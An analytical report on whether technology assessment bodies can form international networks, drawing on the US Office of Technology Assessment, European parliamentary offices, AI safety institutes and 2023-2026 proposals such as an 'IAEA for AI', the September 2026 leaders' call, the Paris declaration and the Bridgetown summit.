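# Can technology assessment bodies be networked internationally? Lessons from the IAEA and similar agencies

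## What technology assessment bodies do and what networking them means

Technology assessment is the organised study of what a technology can do and its likely benefits and harms, to inform public decisions. An assessment body is a standing organisation whose main job is that study. Parliaments have run such bodies since the 1970s, mostly small offices that write reports for legislators. Since 2023, governments have also set up AI institutes, a different kind of assessment body that tests advanced AI models.

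Technologies spread easily across borders, but most of the offices that assess them do not work internationally, which raises the question of whether they could form a network. A network here means a lasting arrangement in which separate bodies share methods, results or work while each keeps its own staff and mandate. The obvious comparison is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. But the IAEA is a single organisation with its own legal powers, and its inspectors do a job that most assessment bodies have never attempted. The terms therefore need to be defined before the comparison can be useful.

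Technology assessment has no single authoritative definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a history of the first such office. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, offers a broad one in *Emerging technology governance* (2023): an evidence-based, interactive process that brings to light the social, economic, environmental and legal consequences of new technology. The OECD also describes what specialists call the Collingridge dilemma: rules made early, when little is known, may choke a useful technology, but rules made late may be very expensive or impossible to apply. Assessment is supposed to ease this dilemma by helping people learn more while there is still time to act.

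### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) because it felt it had less access to scientific advice than the president, who could call on scientists throughout the executive branch. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that congressional committees often had to rely on testimony from the same scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money. *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* set up the OTA to supply "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology.

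The governing board was designed for party balance, with six senators and six representatives, half from each party, and a non-voting director. A study could start only at the request of a committee chair, the board, or the director in consultation with the board. The board could subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote, and executive agencies had to give the office information on request. The office could not operate laboratories, pilot plants or test facilities, a restriction that matters a good deal for what came later. Its analysts worked from documents and expert panels, with a lot of help from contractors.

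The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) produced about 750 publications in just over two decades, from full assessments to workshop proceedings, on subjects that included energy, health care and national security. Its annual budget grew from $2 million in fiscal year 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995. Its reports set out policy options without recommending one. Congress already had an audit office and a quick-turnaround research service, but in *The OTA Legacy*, the OTA's staff described their work as deeper and more technical than that of either.

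The office closed on 29 September 1995, nine months after Republicans took control of both chambers. According to the Los Angeles Times (1995), the closure saved $22 million a year and eliminated all 200 jobs. Budget-cutting prompted it, but the Congressional Research Service traces complaints about the office back to the 1970s. The most common complaint, from supporters as well as opponents, was that it worked too slowly. A study with thorough peer review could take 18 months or more, and by then Congress had sometimes already voted.

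Critics also accused the OTA of bias. In the 1980s its analysts doubted that President Reagan's planned missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative, would work. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of setting out to discredit the programme, and experts from the programme and from Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, questioned the technical accuracy of one study. Three outside analysts whom the OTA's director chose as reviewers commended the study, but Heritage replied that the three were unsympathetic to missile defence. Rush Holt, who later served in Congress, thought the OTA had simply seen that the technology would not perform as claimed and had reported it.

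The argument that prevailed in 1995 was that the OTA duplicated other agencies' work. Representative Ron Packard, who chaired the subcommittee in charge of the budget, conceded on the House floor that the OTA had "done a good job" but argued that other agencies could do the same job. Few members of Congress had a strong reason to oppose him. "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one," said John Gibbons, who had run the office for 14 years, in a newspaper article preserved in the online archive *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*.

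Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so the OTA still exists in law, but it has no money, board or staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, gradually took over its function. The GAO published its first technology assessment, on biometrics for border control, in November 2002, seven years after the OTA shut. Brown (2026), in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, lists more than forty GAO assessments since 2019, finished or in progress.

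European parliaments had meanwhile copied the idea. The Netherlands founded its office in 1986, and France, Denmark, Britain, Germany and the European Parliament set up theirs at around the same time. Most now belong to a shared network, EPTA. They adapted the OTA's method, which relied on experts and organised interest groups. The Danes in particular brought in lay citizens, on the view that whether a technology is worth having is partly a question of values. Two offices can therefore assess the same technology and produce results that are hard to compare.

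### A body that runs its own tests

In November 2023 Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) treats these three as a new type of institution. They are government bodies staffed by technical specialists, they focus on the safety of advanced AI rather than AI policy in general, and they have no power to regulate. Their main activity is evaluation, which means running structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The British institute's early evaluations tested whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, give expert-level help in chemistry and biology, or take long sequences of actions by itself in ways people might struggle to control. They also tested how easily a user could trick a model into producing content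 its developer had tried to block.

An OTA analyst could have written a very good report on any of those questions, but Congress had barred the office by statute from running the tests itself. This did little harm for most technologies of the time, because engineers could describe a power station or a missile well enough for an outsider to reason about it. But the developers of a new large AI model do not fully know what it can do until somebody tries it, so an office that only reads about such models will tend to lag behind.

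The AI institutes have laboratories, which the OTA lacked, but the British institute doesn't have the subpoena power that the OTA's board had. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the UK institute cannot legally compel a company to share a model and depends on the goodwill of the leading developers. Araujo and colleagues suspect that this goodwill comes partly from companies expecting stricter rules later if they refuse a government. That is plausible, but it means that access depends on how credible the threat of stricter rules looks in a given year.

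The institutes differ more than their shared name suggests. In 2024 Britain had committed around £100 million to its institute and hired dozens of researchers, while the American institute had $10 million and about a dozen staff. Japan's institute announced that it would do no research and development of its own and planned to draw on its partners' evaluations, so an international network was part of its design from the start.

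### Four jobs under one name

"Assessment" covers several jobs, and a proposal for an international body can slide from one to another without anybody noticing.

Watching means scanning for developments that may matter later, as GAO does in its trend papers. The latest, from April 2026, looks at neural implants for human augmentation, general-purpose robots and the removal of debris from orbit. Watching takes curious people and public sources, and it is the easiest of the four to share across borders because nobody has to grant permission.

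Testing means running trials on the technology itself. The UK's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, recently measured how well AI models perform at hacking tasks. It compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which stay on their developers' servers. Recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Producing such a result requires access to the models, skilled staff, and a method that another laboratory could repeat.

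Summarising the science means working out what the published research as a whole supports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does this for climate. Its authors review other people's studies and run none for the panel. The hard part is getting experts, and then governments, to agree on the wording. Much of the OTA's output also falls into this category, though it includes some watching.

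Verification means checking independently whether a state's or company's statement about its own activities is true. IAEA inspectors do this when they compare a government's declared stock of nuclear material with what is in the building. Verification requires a right of entry and a prior declaration or promise to check.

Testing and verification are the two functions most easily confused, because both involve outside experts examining something that belongs to someone else. Suppose an institute tests a company's model and finds it poor at designing pathogens. The institute still does not know whether the company has a stronger model elsewhere, or whether the version it later sells is the one the institute tested. An inspector could settle both points without forming an opinion on whether the model is dangerous. A government that wants verification will not get it by paying for testing, however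 good the tests are.

### Three ways to join the work up

The loosest form of network is a club of equal offices whose members meet, compare methods and perhaps run a joint exercise. EPTA is one, and so is the network of AI institutes now called NAAIMES. A member state has to provide only some staff time and some candour about how its own office works, and no member has to act on what another finds. States give up more if the club moves to mutual recognition, an agreement to accept another member's test results without repeating the tests. Each state then gives up the final decision on some questions about products its own citizens use, and has to trust a laboratory it does not control.

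A central agency that works through national counterparts requires more from states. The international organisation has its own staff, budget and legal powers, but national offices do much of the daily work. Under IAEA safeguards, the agency's system for checking nuclear material, a national authority keeps the accounts and the agency's inspectors check them. The state keeps its experts and most of its routine work, but it is no longer the sole judge of its own facts, because foreign inspectors may look at the books, visit the site and report discrepancies to other countries. It also has to pay dues and accept treaty obligations that the next government will inherit.

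The alternative to a network is a single agency that does everything, including the testing. Governments would send it models, or make companies do so, and rely on its verdicts. States would have to hand over expertise and sensitive information, and they would lose the ability to get a second opinion, because a country that has closed its own laboratory cannot check the agency's work. No such body exists for AI at world scale. The closest is the European Union's AI Office, which evaluates general-purpose models and has regulatory powers across the member states. It relies on shared law and courts that the rest of the world does not have.

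Not every form suits every job. A club is enough for watching, and it can manage testing if its members' laboratories are good enough. It looks weak for verification, because it can only send its members' own offices as inspectors, and a state that distrusts a rival is unlikely to accept an inspection by that rival's office.

### What would count as success

Meetings, joint statements and new members are easy to count, but they are weak evidence that a network works. Three tests are harder to pass, and the OTA struggled with all three even though it worked within a single country.

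Members should accept one another's results, which means that an office, or the government behind it, acts on a partner's finding without redoing the work. The missile-defence quarrel shows how difficult this can be. The critics and the analysts shared a language, a legal system and a Congress, yet a favourable review by outside experts persuaded none of the critics, who objected to the choice of reviewers. An office or government will find it harder still to accept an unwelcome finding from a foreign government's laboratory about a product of its own country's leading company.

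Results should reach decision-makers before the vote or product release they bear on. AI leaves much less time for this. If open models trail closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, a study of a new closed model that took the OTA's 18 months would appear roughly a year after anybody could download something equivalent. There is also a tradeoff between speed and acceptance. Peer review helped make OTA reports authoritative but also made them late, and a network that adds a round of international consultation would delay its reports further.

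Finally, the work should survive a change of government. A founding statute does not guarantee this, as the OTA's unrepealed act shows. A better sign is whether the office keeps publishing the same kind of work after its founders leave power. Britain's institute changed its name but continued testing after the Conservative government that created it left office. The American institute also still exists, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its condition is much less clear. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. By November, its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*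 (2026) added that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. A partner institute abroad that had been counting on American results would now have to find them elsewhere or run the tests itself.

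## Deciding what an international network is for: the proposals compared

People have proposed international bodies for AI since 2023, often by naming a precedent, such as an IAEA for AI or a CERN for AI, after the European particle physics laboratory. A precedent is quick to explain, but it can hide a designer's first choice, which is whether the body will watch, test, summarise the science or verify. That choice largely settles who has to join and what powers the body needs. Any country can usefully join a body that summarises research, but a verification body is of little use unless the few countries with relevant activities to verify are members.

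### The 2023 proposals

In spring 2023 three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for a body like the IAEA to govern work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, soon backed the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland who chaired The Elders, a group of retired leaders, compared the moment with the start of the nuclear age in 1945. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) disputed the comparison with nuclear weapons, pointing out that they had posed a known and quantifiable danger from early in their development.

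People who want an "IAEA for AI" can want quite different things, because the IAEA both promotes peaceful nuclear energy and inspects it. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities listed eight functions that international bodies might perform and grouped them into four model institutions.

A Commission on Frontier AI would summarise for governments the science on the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate science. It would have no power over anyone. Ho and colleagues worried that there was little research on advanced AI to summarise and that politics would influence the work. The UN has since set up a scientific panel on AI that does roughly this job.

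An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them, and perhaps check whether they comply. Its precedents include the IAEA, the UN's civil aviation agency and the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' anti-money-laundering rules. Its members would be governments, possibly alongside companies and other groups. But AI may change faster than the standards, and states need some reason to join.

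Their other two proposed institutions would do much less assessment. A Frontier AI Collaborative, a public-private partnership modeled on the vaccine alliance Gavi, would bring advanced AI to countries that cannot build it. An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers computing power and access to models, much as CERN gives physicists an accelerator. Its staff would do some testing as part of their research, if companies gave them access to the models, but the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most useful.

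Ho and colleagues also matched functions to aims in a grid. They marked compliance monitoring as a "maybe" for keeping AI development safe and a "yes" for managing geopolitical risk. Yet they expected adequate monitoring to be highly difficult across major geopolitical divides, so the countries between which verification matters most are also the least likely to allow it.

World leaders mostly did not make these distinctions. According to *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, they most often suggested some version of the governance organisation, the model with the widest remit. The same article warned the UN against creating a broad agency without a specific mandate. The Carnegie Endowment predicted that several overlapping institutions would emerge for different purposes, rather than a single agency.

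### Certifying countries instead of companies

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed an International AI Organization, meant to provide the benefits of an inspectorate without sending foreign inspectors into AI companies. It would set minimum standards for how countries oversee their AI industries, and each country's own regulator would apply those standards to local companies. The organisation would examine each country's system and decide whether to certify it. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and might also stop selling those countries specialised chips.

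Sanctions often fail because each country would rather others bore the cost of imposing them. One version of this scheme addresses that problem by requiring a country to write the import ban into its own law before it can be certified. The ban then applies by default, and governments would have to act together to avoid enforcing it.

States with leading AI companies could keep foreigners away from their models. This matters because, as Trager and colleagues warn, a government might try to use a monitoring body to obtain another country's technology. Poorer states could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them instead of building that capacity from nothing. The board would include states with and without frontier AI, technical experts and civil society. The scheme leaves out military and intelligence AI, on the grounds that most frontier development is commercial and that arms control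 would go more slowly.

The import ban looks very hard to enforce. A car or a payroll program carries no mark showing which AI its designers used, so customs officers would have to take the exporter's word or audit its suppliers. The threat of a ban also depends on which countries join early. If the United States stayed out, every certified country would have to stop buying goods made with American AI, and few seem likely to do so. Trager and colleagues wanted states to agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a global summit, but three years later the organisation does not exist.

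### An agency built around chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) relies on a ban on chips, which customs officers can count, unlike AI-assisted goods. Belfield starts with national rules under which companies would tell their government before starting a very large training run, currently one of more than 10²⁶ calculations, and would later report on the use of their biggest data centres. An auditor could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late response may mean that the chip is busy with an undeclared training run. This check would tell the auditor whether a chip is in use, but not what it is computing.

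An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor these national systems. It would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. Belfield would build the agency out of the network of AI institutes in five phases: run the first evaluations, develop the network, draw up safeguards through the series of AI summits, begin monitoring compliance, and then try out audits and inspections of data centres. Inspections, which most people picture when they hear "IAEA for AI", would thus come last.

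A Secure Chips Agreement, which Belfield compares to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), would give countries an incentive to join, because a country without a certified system could not import advanced chips. Belfield's remaining institution would build AI instead of assessing it. The United States and its allies would carry out the largest training runs together, in a public-private partnership, at well-guarded sites.

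Belfield thinks the nuclear system is worth copying because the AI industry is so concentrated. Each of the goods that nuclear suppliers have agreed to control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. Regulators could focus on five to ten of the biggest AI companies. Belfield concedes that the case weakens if algorithms improve a lot, or if companies learn to spread training across many sites.

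Gains in training efficiency are a reason to take that concession seriously. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, if a model takes 10²⁶ calculations to train and falls under the rules, an equally capable model two years later would take 10²⁵ and fall outside them. Belfield expects the threshold to rise over time so that it catches only the largest systems, which would put the later model even further below it. Exempting such models is a problem if some particular skill, such as designing a pathogen, stays dangerous however little computation it requires, but not if the danger always lies in the newest model.

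*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more drastic use of verification. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Under the proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict dangerous research and the scale of AI training until development can go ahead safely. People would keep the safe AI applications they already have. The plan relies heavily on verification because the two governments do not trust each other.

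This proposal would restrict states' freedom more than any of the others. But it makes clear what an inspector would look for, because a country either complies with a limit on training or doesn't. An agency with a mandate to verify would have little to do without a commitment of this kind to check.

### The leaders' call of September 2026

National leaders joined the debate on 21 September 2026, when Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It had 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Most were European, but the leaders of Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan also signed.

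The signatories want companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and evaluation by outsiders with enough access to judge the risks. They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want the UN's members to use existing mechanisms and to "explore creating an international institution" that would be "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states" once AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

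The leaders asked UN members only to "explore" an institution, although *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) described them as calling for binding international oversight. Their request for "mandatory" testing is also weaker than it sounds, because it appears in a list of things for companies to put in their own protocols, and the leaders do not say who would make it mandatory. They also do not name any limit or declaration for the institution to verify.

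Convening states at capability thresholds is a more concrete idea. Governments would have to meet once a model reached some agreed level of ability, perhaps at designing weapons. Finding out whether a model has reached that level requires testing, preferably before the company releases the model. The new institution would therefore need either its own laboratories or a dependable supply of results from the AI institutes.

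A day after the launch, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, listed the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as notable absentees. The call therefore lacked the two countries that produce the strongest models and all three that founded the first AI institutes. An institution made up only of the signatories could set standards and summarise research, but it would have few frontier models to verify. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, separately planned to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming G20 presidency.

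A few days before the call, Robinson had returned to the subject in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, written with Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026). The paper argued that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. But these two precedents suggest different jobs for an international network. Nuclear inspectors check what governments declare, whereas the World Health Organization depends heavily on what governments choose to report about outbreaks.

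In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) wrote that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, welcomed the leaders' calls but thought the urgency required practical solutions.

### Singapore, Paris and Bridgetown

Singapore had signed the call, and on 26 September its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, raised the idea of a treaty at the UN General Assembly. He urged states to explore all options, "including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards", which was more tentative than the proposal newspapers reported. In a framework convention, states agree on principles and institutions first and leave the details to later agreements, as they did for climate change. Balakrishnan added that any durable arrangement must give every state a meaningful stake.

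Balakrishnan also said that the world may need an institution to set common technical standards for AI, and offered the International Telecommunication Union and the IAEA as models. The IAEA is an unusual choice for this purpose, since most people invoke it for its inspectors. Balakrishnan flatly disagreed with people like Scher and colleagues about slowing down. The minister said it was too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake.

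A framework convention can cover almost any function. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a design from the Canadian think tank CIGI, sorts AI into tiers of risk. Low-risk systems would need no international rules, and higher-risk ones would need licences based on common standards. Developers could build very high-risk systems only inside an international joint laboratory, and the treaty would forbid extreme-risk systems until adequate safety measures existed. The treaty might create a political council, a scientific commission, an agency to monitor compliance, the laboratory, and a way to settle disputes. This design covers three of Ho and colleagues' four models, so a government that endorses a framework convention has not yet decided what an international network should do.

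The governments that met in Paris on 9 November chose a purpose more clearly. Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which creates no agency. They agreed to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and create a public repository for them. They expect existing networks, including NAAIMES, to help make evaluation methods and results more comparable. On incident reporting, they only recognised the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

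Britain, France and Japan all signed in Paris after staying out of the September call. One simple reading is that these three will commit to joint testing but are warier of a new institution, though governments have many reasons for signing or not signing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed, while Google was not on the first list. Stanciuc reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) that CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the document does too little to bind its signatories. The complaint is right, because the developers promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves a reluctant company plenty of room to avoid it.

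The UN held its own summit two weeks later in Bridgetown, co-hosted by Barbados. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the 2026 General Assembly, up from three in 2017. At the summit, Guterres called for talks on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), it would include common approaches to testing, shared safety measures, standards, transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot do all this alone.

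Guterres wants states to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to press states to meet the deadline. The Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025), a campaign for firm limits on what AI may do, is a discouraging precedent. It gave governments until the end of 2026 to reach an agreement, but five weeks before that deadline Guterres was still asking them to begin discussions.

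In 2023 Guterres supported something like the IAEA. His 2026 request lists what a framework should contain but doesn't define the body that would deliver it. According to 谭's report for China's state news agency, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (2026), he told the summit that countries have no single model for dealing with AI risk and should cooperate through comparable evaluations and shared terms. That sounds closer to a network than to an agency, although he also wants independent oversight to back the framework and insists that the UN has the legitimacy to lead.

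The argument for the UN is its broad membership. Guterres noted that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July, had never taken part in a discussion on AI. Their priorities differ from those of the countries that build frontier models. The summit's document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips for countries to share.

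Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted a more immediate measure, a "kill switch" that would let a small country cut off a company's models in an emergency. She would make it a condition of sale. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, suggested that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before they can sell in a market. Both proposals use access to customers as leverage, as Trager and colleagues had suggested in 2023. A country can restrict that access without an international agency, though a small one has much more influence if its neighbours do the same.

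### Distributed expertise or a central agency

In mid-October, after more than 30 countries had signed the September call, Komaitis (2026) replied to it in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*. Komaitis considers independent testing and common standards essential but doubts the case for a new institution. Few public bodies can test frontier AI, so governments rely on the companies they are trying to regulate for evidence. A new headquarters would not fix that shortage, so Komaitis proposes building up expertise in many countries and then connecting it.

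The model is the Internet, which no single organisation runs. One organisation develops the technical standards that let networks exchange data, regional registries hand out addresses, and another body coordinates names. Internet security developed in a similar way. In 1988 a self-copying program, the Morris worm, disrupted much of the Internet, and the response was confused. An emergency response centre followed, but it never became a world authority. Companies, universities and governments formed their own response teams, which in 1990 got a forum, FIRST, for exchanging information.

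Komaitis proposes that national and regional institutes test AI models, investigate incidents and challenge companies' claims. They would share standards, accreditation to show that an institute can handle frontier systems securely, and controlled access to the models. The network would benefit partly from its variety, since a researcher in Nairobi may spot a problem with language or public services that an evaluator in Silicon Valley misses. But institutes also need to be able to use each other's results, so an evaluation done in London should be comparable with one done in Nairobi.

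Supporters of a central agency reasonably answer that networks of this kind work among people who want to cooperate. An operator that ignores Internet standards can't connect its network, so the standards are largely self-enforcing, but an AI company that refuses a test still has a working product. Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the Internet, and that concentration makes refusal easier, because a government may have no other source for a comparable model. The National University of Singapore's *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* argues for an International AI Agency on these grounds. Many leading companies ask for trust while resisting outside scrutiny, and voluntary commitments are no substitute for public authority.

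The treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectorate like the IAEA, and members who suspect a violation consult one another. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recounts that the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons under the treaty until defectors exposed the work. A forum of cooperative experts is unlikely to catch a member who is hiding something.

The example does not prove that an agency would have caught the programme. The IAEA had inspectors, yet Chatham House, which rates its record very highly, counts Iraq in the late 1980s as a failure. AI could also be harder to inspect than nuclear material. *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (2026) describes it as more diffuse and its output as hard to verify. Still, an inspectorate might find a violation that a forum would not look for.

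Komaitis therefore has the better case on testing, because the skills are scarce, local knowledge counts, and a second laboratory can catch the first one's mistakes. The agency's supporters have the better case on verification, because somebody needs the authority to insist on it. Even Komaitis's network would need a little centralisation, since somebody has to decide which institutes deserve accreditation and which may handle unreleased models.

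Funding gets much less attention than structure in these proposals. The September call and the Paris declaration specify neither a budget nor a funder. Ho and colleagues' Collaborative and Belfield's joint training project would be public-private partnerships. At Bridgetown, Guterres proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, which would pay for skills in poorer countries but would not by itself support a laboratory or an inspectorate. The source of the money also matters. The US Office of Technology Assessment depended on a single legislature and did not survive a change of majority there. A body funded by AI companies would have to convince people that its favourable results could be trusted.

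### Which disagreements concern the job

| Proposal | Main job | Form | Members | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI (2023) | Summarising the science | Expert commission | Governments | None over states or companies |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization (2023) | Setting standards, perhaps verifying | Central agency | Governments, perhaps companies | May monitor compliance |
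| International AI Organization (2023) | Verifying national oversight | Agency working through national regulators | States, perhaps a small group first | Certifies countries; members restrict trade with the rest |
| International AI Agency (2024) | Testing, later verifying | Agency grown from the AI institutes | Allies at first | Certification needed to import advanced chips; inspections last |
| Coalition to limit training (2025) | Verifying limits | Treaty coalition | Led by the US and China | Restricts training and research |
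| September call (2026) | Standards, verification, convening states | Possible new institution | UN members | Still to be explored |
| Singapore's framework convention (2026) | Principles and standards | Treaty, perhaps with an institution | UN members | Left open |
| Paris declaration (2026) | Testing, incident reporting | Existing networks | Governments and companies | None of its own |
| Bridgetown framework (2026) | Testing, oversight, help for poorer states | Left open | UN members | Left open |
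| Internet-style network (2026) | Testing | Linked institutes | Institutes, with governments, companies and civil society | Accreditation |

The deepest disagreement is over whether an international body should hold AI development back. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to enforce a limit, while Balakrishnan wants safeguards on a race that will continue, and no choice of structure can reconcile the two. Governments also differ on whether to verify anything at all. The September signatories raised verification as a possibility, and the Paris signatories mentioned it without providing a means. The Bridgetown participants added another dispute about purpose, because money and staff used to build capacity in poorer countries are not available for testing frontier models.

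The other disagreements are mostly about form. Trager and colleagues and Belfield all want an outside check on national regulators, but they differ over which goods to withhold from countries that fail it and how close the checkers should get to the machines. Komaitis and Belfield propose nearly the same first steps, although their positions look opposed. Both would have AI institutes test models and develop the network between them, and their proposals diverge only when Belfield's agency begins to monitor compliance. A government that is undecided about a central agency can therefore fund joint testing now without committing to one. If its main worry is a rival's secret training runs, it would do better to start negotiating the limit or declaration that inspectors would one day check.

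## Linking existing assessment offices: the parliamentary, health and UN experience

Assessment offices were working across borders long before the first AI institutes were founded. European parliamentary offices formed a network in 1990, European health agencies formed one in 2006, and the United Nations ran a technology warning service from the 1980s. Only the health agencies now produce joint findings that governments must take into account. A plausible explanation, which the cases support in part, is that joint work lasts when the law obliges members to use it and when it keeps facts separate from national value judgements.

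### Parliamentary offices

The six parliamentary offices that existed in Europe in 1990 formed the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA), according to ITAS, a research institute in Karlsruhe. By 2012 EPTA had 14 full and 4 associate members (TAB, *EPTA network as guest in Barcelona*, 2012). Lithuania and Spain joined about a decade later, bringing the total to 25. Members outside Europe include the US Government Accountability Office, which became an associate in 2002, and offices in Japan, Mexico, Chile and South Korea, which have joined since.

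Nentwich (2016), in *The European Parliamentary Technology Assessment (EPTA) Network*, told a Finnish parliamentary committee that EPTA was a network, not an association, with a light structure and a presidency that changes every year. A full member must serve a parliament and have its own budget and secretariat. Joint work therefore depends on the resources members can spare, plus an occasional EU grant. The members hold a council meeting and a conference each autumn.

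Three or more EPTA members can start a joint project if they leave it open to the others. The boards of the member offices review the proposal, and the directors or the council then decide. EPTA's *Organisational rules* make the outcome "the sole responsibility of the participating members." This rule avoids conflict, because an office that dislikes a project can stay out of it. But it also means that EPTA as a whole never endorses a finding, so a joint report has no more authority in a parliament than the offices that wrote it.

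The first joint project, EUROpTA, ran from 1998 to 1999 with partial funding from an EU research programme. *Cross-European Technology Assessment* recounts that some members wanted to work together on method, so they studied how well assessments involving the public had worked rather than assessing a technology. Later projects addressed specific issues, including privacy and genetically modified crops, and EPTA has published reports on common themes such as productivity. There is little evidence that parliaments have acted on these joint reports, as opposed to reports by their own offices.

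One reason is that a parliamentary office usually answers questions from its own parliament. EPTA labels its members' new projects by country, and a recent German one covers the potential and risks of AI agents. Other parliaments can read the study, but the Bundestag will want it to cover German law and employers, and to be ready before a vote. An office that spent the year negotiating a common text with 24 partners would be neglecting its own parliament's needs.

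The offices also take different forms. EPTA's *The European Parliamentary Technology Assessment Network* describes permanent parliamentary committees, units within a parliament's administration, and independent institutes with a mandate to advise. Finland's member is the parliament's Committee for the Future, which consists of politicians. An independent institute can sign a joint conclusion on gene editing as a piece of research, but a committee of politicians that signs it is taking a political position, so its members will want to negotiate the wording.

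Even two offices of the same kind may reach different answers without either being wrong. A care robot, for example, has different effects in a country where most old people live with their children than in one where most live alone, and much of what a parliament wants to know is about such effects. *Cross-European Technology Assessment* distinguishes pan-European work, which aims at a collective Europe, from cross-European work, which treats the variety of approaches and cultures as useful in itself. EPTA has mostly done the second kind. That is a reasonable choice for parliaments, though it gives them a set of national views to compare instead of one result to rely on.

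### Attempts to spread the model

Much of Europe had no parliamentary technology assessment office, and the EU paid for a project to change that. The Danish Board of Technology led the project, PACITA (Parliaments and Civil Society in Technology Assessment), from 2011 to 2015. Its partners studied whether countries without an office could set one up, trained people in the methods, and ran trial assessments in several countries at once. The project launched a web portal for technology assessment in October 2012 and held its second European conference in Berlin in February 2015, shortly before the grant ended.

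PACITA's results are hard to judge. Lithuania was one of the countries it studied, and the Lithuanian parliament's Committee for the Future joined EPTA, but about six years after the project finished. PACITA may have helped by leaving behind people who knew what a technology assessment body was for, but it could not make a parliament want one, which is what a new office needs most.

The Global Technology Assessment initiative (globalTA) tried to go beyond Europe. *The need for an International Technology Assessment* (Ladikas, 2019) announced that institutions from Austria, Germany and the Netherlands would launch it to seek consensus on the basics of good practice and support for joint assessments of important technologies. The paper conceded that existing methods came from rich countries, mostly European ones, and would need to change to be useful elsewhere. Membership was open to parliamentary,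 governmental and academic institutions, and more than 30 institutions have joined.

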